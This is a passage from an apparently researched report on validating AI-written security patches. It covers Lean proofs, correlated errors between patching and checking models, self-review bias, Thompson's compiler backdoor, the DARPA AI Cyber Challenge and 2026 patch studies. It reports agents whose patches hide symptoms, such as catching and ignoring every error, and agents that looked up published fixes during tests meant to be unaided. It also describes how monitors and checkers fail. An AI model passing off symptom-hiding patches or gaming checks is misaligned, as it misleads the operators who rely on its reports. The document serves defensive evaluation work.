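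kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib, that is, ran it on huge numbers of unusual and malformed inputs. In 105 million executions, a figure that jmason.ie (2026) quotes from the post, the Lean application code had no memory errors at all. The fuzzing still found two bugs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on and that the proofs assume to be correct.

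A specification for the scheduler can also be too narrow. With the root-cause fix in place, an agent could prove that `set_name` never writes outside the 64-byte field. But a name of exactly 64 bytes leaves no room for the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C, so code that prints the name may read past the field and reveal the contents of neighbouring memory. The proof would still be valid, because the specification covers only writing.

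Proofs also depend on software outside them. Lean (2026) lists SampCert among its successes. SampCert generates the random noise that protects individuals' data in published statistics. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in its cloud, but users have to trust the custom tool that extracts the deployed code. The kernel can also contain errors. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports that a failed attempt to disprove the Collatz conjecture exposed one, which Lean's developers quickly patched.

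An agent can write the specification as well as the proof. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which AI studies a codebase, specifies what the code should do and proves theorems about it, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because a theorem can be true but irrelevant. For example, an agent that wrongly believes users can name jobs only when submitting them will specify and prove that submission is safe, but its proof won't cover the other ways to name a job.

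### When patcher and checker make the same mistake

Most patches come without a proof, so the verdict depends on a second look by the same model or another one. The value of that second look depends on how often the checker misses the defects that the patcher missed. If each misses a defect with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*). For *p* = 20%:

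| Correlation | Both miss the defect | Checker's miss rate when the patcher has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% |

A developer that tests the checker on random defects will measure a miss rate of 20% in all three cases. The figures in the right-hand column matter in use, because the checker is there to catch what the patcher missed.

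Humans and models share some blind spots. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses a benchmark in which human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged into the shared codebase, and the other half were found only later. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, a correlation of about 0.17 between human and model detection. Together, the reviewers and the model would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 86% if their misses were independent.

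Different models seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing patches, but a coding study found a similar pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the last. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. If the models' failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group.

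### Faulty patches among the approved ones

A checker also has to pass good patches, so its miss rate alone doesn't show how far its approval can be trusted. Suppose half of all patches are faulty, and the checker catches 90% of those while passing 95% of the good ones. Of 1,000 patches, it approves 50 faulty ones and 475 good ones, so about 9.5% of the approved patches are faulty.

A better patcher lowers that figure sharply. If only a tenth of the patches are faulty, the same checker approves 10 faulty and 855 good ones, so 1.2% of the approved patches are faulty. The share of patches that are faulty before checking has to be measured in experiments with real patches.

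Adding a second checker with the same error rates, and approving only patches that pass both, also reduces the share of approved patches that are faulty if the two checkers' mistakes are independent. If half of the patches are again faulty before checking, the share falls from 9.5% to 1.1%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 9.5%.

### Models judging their own code

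Developers already have models review code written by the same family of models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, so much of the code it checks was written by Claude. Anthropic estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But that estimate doesn't measure self-review, because Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code with those bugs. The bugs had also escaped earlier checks, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

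Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, measured self-review directly. They collected implementations that agents had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Ten models then judged these implementations without being told who had written them. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

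Several models also accepted their own wrong implementations more often than those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of other models'. Even if Opus 5.5 had accepted every correct implementation it had written, 47.6% of its approvals of its own code would still have been wrong, compared with 50% with no review.

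In 94% to 98% of reviews, the models wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. But a model's tests rejected the wrong implementation and passed the correct one paired with it in only 2% to 13% of cases. A model that misreads the request can repeat the mistake in its tests.

These results come from ordinary Python programming, and the wrong implementations had already passed their authors' checks. Models also wrote the requests, which no person reviewed, so some of the failures may reflect unclear wording. A security patch can have a clearer criterion, such as whether a 5,000-byte name still crashes the scheduler. Models may therefore judge patches for memory errors better than these figures suggest.

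Some of the leniency depends on whether the model reviews its patch in the conversation where it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches and rate how likely each was to be correct. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The models mainly overrated their incorrect patches. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to produce the effect, and letting it reason more did not reliably remove the effect.

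In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, several models favoured their own mistakes even though every review took place in a fresh environment, so starting a new session for each review may not prevent this. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cautions that a model may rate its own answers more highly because they are better. That is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since every implementation in the comparison had failed the hidden tests. More plausibly, the model accepts the mistake because it understands the request in the same way as it did when writing the code.

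Self-review can still help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reread their solutions to 116 programming-contest problems without running them. The share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but stayed at 91.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, whose review fixed three solutions and broke three others. GPT-5.5 could evidently find many of its own mistakes by rereading, which is a good reason to have a model reread its patch but not to trust its conclusion that the patch is correct.

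### A compromised tool can hide its own compromise

The discussion so far has assumed that the tools are reliable and only the model makes mistakes. But an attacker may already have exploited a critical flaw in training infrastructure, and may have altered the tools that the agent uses to check its patch.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code that people can read into a binary that computers can run. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts how Thompson made two changes to a C compiler. The first made it add a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. The second made it add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source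 code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the existing binary would produce another compromised compiler.

Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting binaries, to hide the attack. He successfully tried the compromised compiler on another group at Bell Labs, his employer, and they never noticed. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code, and that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, or even in hardware.

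David A. Wheeler's paper gives a detailed justification and demonstration of a defence called diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. The defender has a suspect compiler binary, A, the source code it supposedly came from, and a second compiler, T, from elsewhere:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, although its binary usually differs from A because T translates code in its own way.
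2. Use this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If the two are identical, A matches its source code. Any hidden modification in A would also have to appear in the result, but the result was compiled from the clean source code by way of T. T doesn't have to be perfect or even free of malicious code, as long as nothing in it affects this compilation. The builds must be repeatable, because even a date stamp in a binary would make the two differ.

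Wheeler also recommends first compiling A's source code with A, to check that the compiler can reproduce itself. He points out that passing this check doesn't rule out an attack. Thompson's compiler would pass it, because the attack makes the compiler reproduce itself. The agent has the same problem if it tests its patch only with tools on a machine that an attacker may control, because a modified test program can report success whatever the patch does.

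Developers can apply Wheeler's method to compilers and other software in their training infrastructure whose builds they can repeat exactly. The method doesn't work for a model's weights, because no second training system can be expected to reproduce billions of numbers bit for bit. Even where it works, it establishes only that the binary matches the source code, so it would not reveal a missing length check in the source, which would be present in both of the binaries being compared.

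### What makes self-validation stronger

Running the code is most useful when the expected result doesn't come from the agent. A tool called a sanitizer can catch memory errors by stopping a program when it writes outside a field. A fuzzer that sent the scheduler every kind of request, with a sanitizer running, would probably find the rename flaw quickly, even if the agent had never thought of renaming. A missing login check is harder to catch this way, because no tool can flag an error unless somebody has stated who should have access.

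Agents also repair more when an outside check reports a failure. After submitting wrong code, Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next request if they received no message, and 28% to 60% if they received a single message that verification had failed. For two models tested further, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as rejecting the code three times without details. An automatic tool can send such messages, but a person who sent them would be directing the fix.

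Bringing in a different model is less reliable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from the second model's ability than from using two different models. Song also could not verify that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited model output.

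In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, whether review helped depended on which model reviewed the other's solutions. The share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's work, but fell from 91.4% to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's, because GPT-5.5 fixed three wrong solutions but broke 13 correct ones. A developer can limit this damage by letting the reviewing model object to a patch but not rewrite it.

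Letting many models vote does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. For patches, it would be safer to run further tests whenever even one model flags a problem, although this would also delay good patches.

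Proofs provide the strongest check wherever someone can state the requirement precisely. Microsoft already applies them to SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, by translating its engineers' Rust code into Lean. A model developer could do something similar for the most exposed parts of its systems. People would write the specification before anyone knew of a flaw, for instance that the scheduler never starts a job without a valid login, and the agent would have to prove that each patched version satisfies it. Because the specification would already define what counts as "closed", nobody would need to review the patch.

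## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching with no human in the loop

Measuring how often such checks fail in practice requires letting a system find and patch flaws without help, then grading its work. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that drew 42 entrants. Seven reached the final, which began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, which combines language models with conventional security tools to find and patch vulnerabilities on its own.

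The final is the controlled test closest to the full sequence of finding, fixing and verifying, but its results are dated because developers have since replaced the models the systems used. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed it from the organisers' database, the code of all seven systems and discussions with every team. Many of these researchers had built the winning system and others had helped run the competition, so they knew the material well but were not neutral.

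### What the systems received

When the round opened, DARPA cut the teams off from the cloud accounts where their systems ran, so nobody could restart a crashed system, steer a search or correct a patch. The systems could reach the competition's server, approved commercial models and whatever they needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet.

For each task, a system received the source code of an open-source project, a deadline, tools for building and running the code, and one or more harnesses, which are small programs that pass their input into one part of the project. In a full scan, the system had to search all the code the harnesses could reach. In a delta scan, it received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws the change had introduced or exposed. According to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the systems had twelve hours for a full scan and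 six for a delta scan, with up to eight tasks at once. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the logging library Log4j. The organisers' set contained 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old published flaws, so that none could have been in a model's training data. A few were real zero-days that surfaced while the organisers were preparing the tasks. Some tasks contained no planted flaw, and systems could also score points for naturally occurring ones.

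DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) forbade teams to find planted flaws by comparing the code with its public version or by looking for the organisers' programming style.

### What counted as a proof and as a patch

A proof was an input that reliably crashed the project through one of its entry programs. An input also counted if it made a detection tool raise an alarm for a flaw such as command injection or, in some tasks, if it made the program hang. A flaw that triggered none of these was not a vulnerability under the rules. The invented scheduler's missing login check would probably have earned nothing, because the scheduler keeps running normally after accepting the attacker's job.

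A patch was a change to the project's C or Java code that did not alter the entry programs or tests. The competition's server applied it, built the project and ran the functional tests. After the deadline, the organisers replayed every proof of the flaw that they or any team had, and the patch failed if any of them still caused a crash. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rule was meant to reward root-cause fixes. A patch that fixed the scheduler's job-name overflow only where users submit jobs would have failed if a rival had crashed the scheduler by renaming a job and the organisers had recognised both crashes as the same flaw.

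The strength of this check depended on how many others had found the flaw. In DARPA's worked example, one flaw was proved by only one team and not by the organisers, so that team's patch only has to stop the team's own input. This was most likely to happen with natural flaws, because the organisers usually had no proof of their own for them. DARPA therefore also planned a human review of the patches after the round.

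### Points for speed and accuracy

DARPA's formulas give most of the points for patches:

- Time factor = 0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)
- Proof = 2 × time factor
- Patch = 6 × time factor
- Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate

A system earned a bonus for correctly pairing a proof with its patch, equal to half their combined value, and lost points for a wrong pairing. If a system proved a flaw, patched it and paired the proof with the patch halfway through the task, it earned 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9 points. If it had done so immediately, it would have earned 12.

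The accuracy multiplier was lenient. A system lost about 6% of its points for a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't count against it. These penalties are reasonable when maintainers will read every patch before merging it, but far too small when nobody will.

### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. It went through each task roughly as follows:

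1. Build. A manager program compiles the project in several versions, including one that records which code runs. It also divides the task's budget among the other parts of Atlantis.
2. Fuzz. Several fuzzers test the entry programs in parallel and share inputs that reach new code. Language models write scripts that generate inputs in a format the project accepts.
3. Analyse with models. Agents work out which functions the entry programs can reach, pick out suspicious code and write inputs to trigger it. A failed attempt may still be useful, because a fuzzer can sometimes turn it into a working proof.
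4. Check the proof. The manager reruns the crash in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also confirms that the older version of the code doesn't crash. It discards duplicates by comparing which functions were active at the moment of each crash.
5. Write a patch. Atlantis has eight patching agents with different designs. They receive the crash report, search the code for the cause and propose changes until one agent produces a valid patch.
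6. Check the patch. Atlantis rebuilds the project, replays the crash and runs the project's tests, and any failure goes back to the agent as feedback. Before submission, Atlantis replays the other proofs it has collected, and a model judges whether the patch addresses the root cause.
7. Submit. The manager sends the patch to the organisers, paired with its proof.

Team Atlanta describes a patch that passes the replay as only "likely correct". For example, wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches and ignores every error stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. Atlantis could also write patches for flaws it had not proved, but the team chose not to submit them.

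### Flaws found and patched

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all planted flaws, although DARPA's article also describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. The best single system, Atlantis, submitted 31 correct patches, well short of the combined total.

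DARPA counted 18 natural flaws, six in C and twelve in Java. The systems produced eleven patches for them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later put the total at 25 natural flaws in ten projects, of which the systems had patched only twelve. These results are the most relevant to a developer's own code because nobody had planted the flaws for the competition.

The average patch took 45 minutes, and DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a correct pairing. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would buy about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, so the $152 figure probably includes many repeated proofs. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300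 each, although seven systems were duplicating one another's work. The cost per correct patch for each team is more informative:

| Team | Final score | Counted patches | Correct | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 (84%) | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 (79%) | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 (32%) | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 (23%) | $5,400 |
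| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 (100%) | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 (75%) | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 (33%) | $7,800 |

The last column, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures, includes the cost of finding the flaws but not of building the systems. Theori's system was the cheapest and also one of the least accurate. It relied mainly on language models, and the team's leader told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that it would still function without the other tools. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of its wrong patches to bursts of submissions on one or two tasks. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and would otherwise have finished second. Only 79% of the counted patches from Trail of Bits' system were correct, although Trail of Bits (2025) advertised an accuracy above 90%.

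The scores are a poor measure of technical ability, because several systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because the compiled files for a Wireshark task took up about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code, even though it had found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, skipped patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, and hours before the deadline the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names during a test. The final's projects turned out not to have the prefix, but a person still had to catch such mistakes before the final began.

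Finding many of the planted flaws didn't require a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on their own, and these found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Many of these could be triggered only by inputs that random changes rarely produce, such as valid compressed data. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system was given the code change to examine.

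### Patches that passed the checks and were still wrong

Kim and colleagues' logs contain 47 patches from Atlantis, 41 of which passed the checks during the run. The final count was 37 patches, 31 of them correct. Both final figures are ten lower, but we can't infer from this how many patches the human reviewers rejected, because the logs are incomplete and the organisers also removed duplicates.

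Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of manual review more directly. They gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a crashing input for each planted flaw and up to three attempts per run. It produced 53 patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches and found 20 of them wrong, leaving correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws. For MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents in Atlantis, manual review cut the count from 57 to 31. An operator who relied on the automatic checks would have wrongly recorded 20 flaws as fixed with Claude Code, or 26 with MultiRetrieval.

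Some of these patches hid the symptom. For a program stuck in an infinite loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of iterations and left the cause alone. Other patches repaired only one path to a faulty memory function, as the scheduler's bad patch does, when the error was inside the function. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which no test covered. Another removed a call that frees memory, which replaced the crash with a memory leak. In Wireshark, agents trusted a length value in the packet that an attacker can set to anything.

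The more careful competition systems did better than either agent. Team Atlanta got 16% of its counted patches wrong, and Trail of Bits got 21% wrong. The more accurate systems tended to replay several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch, but Zhang and colleagues did not test these measures separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Shellphish fuzzed every patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its patches were correct. However, 11 patches are only enough to show a failure rate below about 24% with 95% confidence, and Shellphish's system may also have submitted patches mainly for easier flaws.

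### The final and the three-part test

The competition meets the requirement for a fix without human direction. People designed the patching agents and wrote general repair advice for some of them in advance, but they did not know the flaws and could not work on the patches during the run.

Detection was less independent. During the final, the organisers sent the systems 13 reports of suspected flaws, eight of them true, and asked them to judge each one. Atlantis also used these reports to guide its own bug-finding, so any flaw it found that way was found with the help of an outside report. The delta scans gave a weaker hint. The changes that contained a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while whole projects had up to 4.9 million lines. Reviewing a recent change is normal work for a coding agent, and nobody told the systems that a particular change was faulty, but finding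 a flaw in a change doesn't show that a system can find the same flaw in the full codebase. The entry programs also showed the systems where attacker-controlled input enters the software.

As a test of validation, each submission resembles the sealed verdict described earlier, because a system sent it before any person judged the patch. Across the seven teams, 99 of the 202 counted patches (49%) were correct. That rate would be far too low for an agent whose patches go live without review. But the lenient scoring let teams gain points from patches they doubted, so a submission was not quite a claim that the flaw was closed. With a harsher penalty, the teams would probably have filtered more strictly, as Shellphish did. The result also depends on people who had written most of the flaws and could test the patches with their own proofs, which a developer searching its live systems would not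 have.

The organisers chose flaws that resembled real ones and could crash a program, but didn't require them to be critical, which means a score of 9.0 or more. Six of the planted flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could not have been critical because they only make a program hang or run out of memory. With scope unchanged, flaws that do only one kind of damage score at most 7.5, as Heartbleed does. A memory overflow in software that listens on a network could score as high as 9.8, but the combined success rate of 68% doesn't show how the systems did on flaws that severe.

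The competition also used other people's code, not a model developer's own. A model developer may well use curl or Log4j, but its job scheduler and internal services have no ready-made entry programs, and their worst flaws may be permission errors that never cause a crash. Five tasks in the final came without entry programs, and DARPA did not score them. Zhang and colleagues list writing entry programs and handling unfamiliar build systems among the steps towards full autonomy that a future competition could test.

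### Follow-up in 2026

After the final, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software. They had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Unlike the competition, the programme involved people, as DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals for which packages to examine and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. Georgia Tech members of the winning team also tested newer coding agents on all 63 of the competition's flaws for Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). Each agent received an input that triggered a crash, so it only had to repair the flaw.

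## Experiments on whether AI-written security patches work

Team Atlanta repeated Zhang and colleagues' test of Claude Code on the same 63 flaws, which makes the rerun the clearest measure of how much patching has improved since the competition. It tried ten combinations of model and coding agent, using the latest versions available in February 2026. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Codex CLI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini CLI ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, ran all five models.

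As in the earlier test, an agent had up to three attempts to fix each flaw, and a program checked each attempt and sent any error back to the agent. The researchers then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand and checked 456 of them a second time.

The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). In the earlier test, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired 33 (52%). Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, because reading the patches took so much work, so a difference of two or three patches between combinations means little. The top score is probably partly luck, and the agent that got it may average fewer than 45. But all ten combinations beat the earlier result, which is good evidence of real progress.

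Many patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. They made up about 20% of the passing patches for the best combinations and 40% for the weakest, compared with 38% in the earlier test. The researchers found 145 such patches, across 34 of the flaws. In the most common fault, with 55 cases, the patch closed the flaw but changed what the program normally does. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the real error was a miscalculated length. In another 28 the new check was too weak. One flaw, in Log4j, let a log message make the program contact another server. Many agents restricted this feature to a few approved protocols, but the correct repair was to switch it off.

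### Choosing between patches from several agents

Team Atlanta also tested whether a model could pick the best patch from several agents' attempts at the same flaw. Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex received three to ten candidates that had all passed the automatic checks, and a warning that some might still be wrong. On flaws with at least one wrong candidate, its choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches for most numbers of candidates, but with seven or eight it only tied with the best agent. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more increased the cost without reliably improving them.

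The researchers think comparing patches helps, because a root-cause fix stands out beside a patch that adds redundant checks or touches unrelated code. No person takes part in the choice, so a developer could use this method without breaking the rule against human direction. But the selector has to choose a patch even if they are all wrong. To validate a patch, it would also need the option to reject every candidate.

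### Stricter tests than stopping the crash

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an easier way to expose bad patches, found by researchers at Northwestern University. When maintainers fix a vulnerability, they often add tests for the correct behaviour. The researchers collected these tests for 112 security bugs in 84 open-source projects and ran AI-written patches against them.

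For one PHP bug, an AI-style patch raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The patch passed all of PHP's existing tests and failed only the one the maintainers had written for the fix. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The newest of the three generations of Claude models in the experiment stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs.

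Some agents also looked up existing fixes instead of working out their own. One used web search to fetch the published fix within its first four tool calls and later cited the page. Another searched the project's version history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. In a test of unaided repair, such lookups mean that a person supplied part of the patch. A human programmer would also search the history, though, and doing so could be the right approach in a developer's own code.

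Coding agents now score very high on benchmarks that test a patch only by replaying the known crash. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, limited to $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a collection of known flaws in C and C++ code. *PatchBench* also notes that the model may remember the published patches, and that a passing patch may suppress the crash without fixing the flaw or may break something else. If a fifth of the passing patches were wrong, as with Team Atlanta's best agents, Codex would have correctly completed about 78% of the tasks.

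The same gap exists outside security. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks. The maintainers would not have merged many of these patches.

Better automatic checks can narrow the gap. AutoPatchBench, Meta's set of 136 C and C++ bugs, adds two checks, according to Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025). It fuzzes the patched program, and it compares the program's state after the patched function returns with the state that a trusted repair produces. A flaw that an agent has just discovered has neither a trusted repair nor the maintainers' tests that the Northwestern method needs.

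### Six complex flaws and 6,480 patches

The largest experiment of 2026 produced much lower rates. In August, Off-by-1 Labs, a new research group at the password-manager company 1Password, published Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The study tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six open-source vulnerabilities whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. Maintainers disclosed all six between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

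| Software | What an attacker can do | CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code through instructions hidden in what the model reads | 10.0 |
| Spring AI, a Java framework | Run code over the network without a login | 9.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code over the network without a login | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message broker | Run code over the network with a login | 8.8 |
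| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox if a user takes some action | 8.3 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain root from an ordinary account | 7.8 |

Half of the flaws are critical. One of them is in a Google coding agent, but the models that tried to repair it were made by Google's competitors.

The researchers tested each model in three modes, in which it wrote its patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. They used nine prompts for each flaw, some with accurate information and others with a wrong cause or a wrong idea for the fix. Repeating each combination 20 times produced 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in total. An automatic check of the records flagged 400 attempts for signs that the model had looked up the official patch. The researchers excluded these because such attempts tend to raise the success rate.

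1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* together give the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed | 49.3% |
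| Flaw fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.3% |
| Flaw not fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password reports as failures, allowing for rounding. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a 47% success rate. That figure apparently includes patches that fixed the flaw but broke something else, which the study does not count as successes.

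The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when all the information in the prompt was accurate and fell to 15% when the stated cause or suggested fix was wrong. The models often followed bad advice even though they had the source code.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, meaning that they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to an evaluator that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input, which may stop the attack in the prompt but not one that uses different characters. A sound repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. 1Password says 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly, which is about two-thirds of the 26.0% that fixed it.

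Each attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. At those prices a clean fix costs about $9.50, but that money buys about four patches, and the buyer does not know which one is clean.

### The tested models also graded the patches

Both models graded every patch, and the one that had written it did so in a fresh session with a different prompt. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades to get their figures. They chose this method partly because the models differed in how they graded their own work, and they had people look at cases where the models disagreed. The paper's critics complain mainly that the models under test produced the headline figures, and its description of the method confirms this.

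flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, draws further problems from the paper's later pages. Ottenheimer cites a section in which the authors compare the automatic grades with their own review and find that they match only 65.9% of the time. He also points out that the graders' answer key for Copy Fail was wrong. It consisted of the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error, a miscount by a single unit. The maintainers corrected this error in their next change, but the key didn't include the correction.

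As a result, the graders overlooked the same error in the models' patches. According to Ottenheimer's account of the paper, 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches reintroduced it, and the graders caught only 24 of these 248. The count of 248 comes from comparing each patch with the corrected fix, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that followed the right general design only moved the vulnerability to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of those as clean.

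Both errors make the models look better than they were. If none of the 224 overlooked Copy Fail patches had already been counted as adding a vulnerability, correcting the error would raise the share of patches that added one from 4.5% to about 8.2%. If the graders had called all 224 clean, the correction would lower the share of clean fixes from 26.0% to 22.3%, before any correction for Chrome.

The graders treated the official patch as the standard, so they may also have marked down sound patches that took another approach. The 65.9% match with human review doesn't show how many errors favoured the models and how many counted against them. But the known errors all favoured the models, so the 26% rate of clean fixes under these conditions is more likely to be too high than too low.

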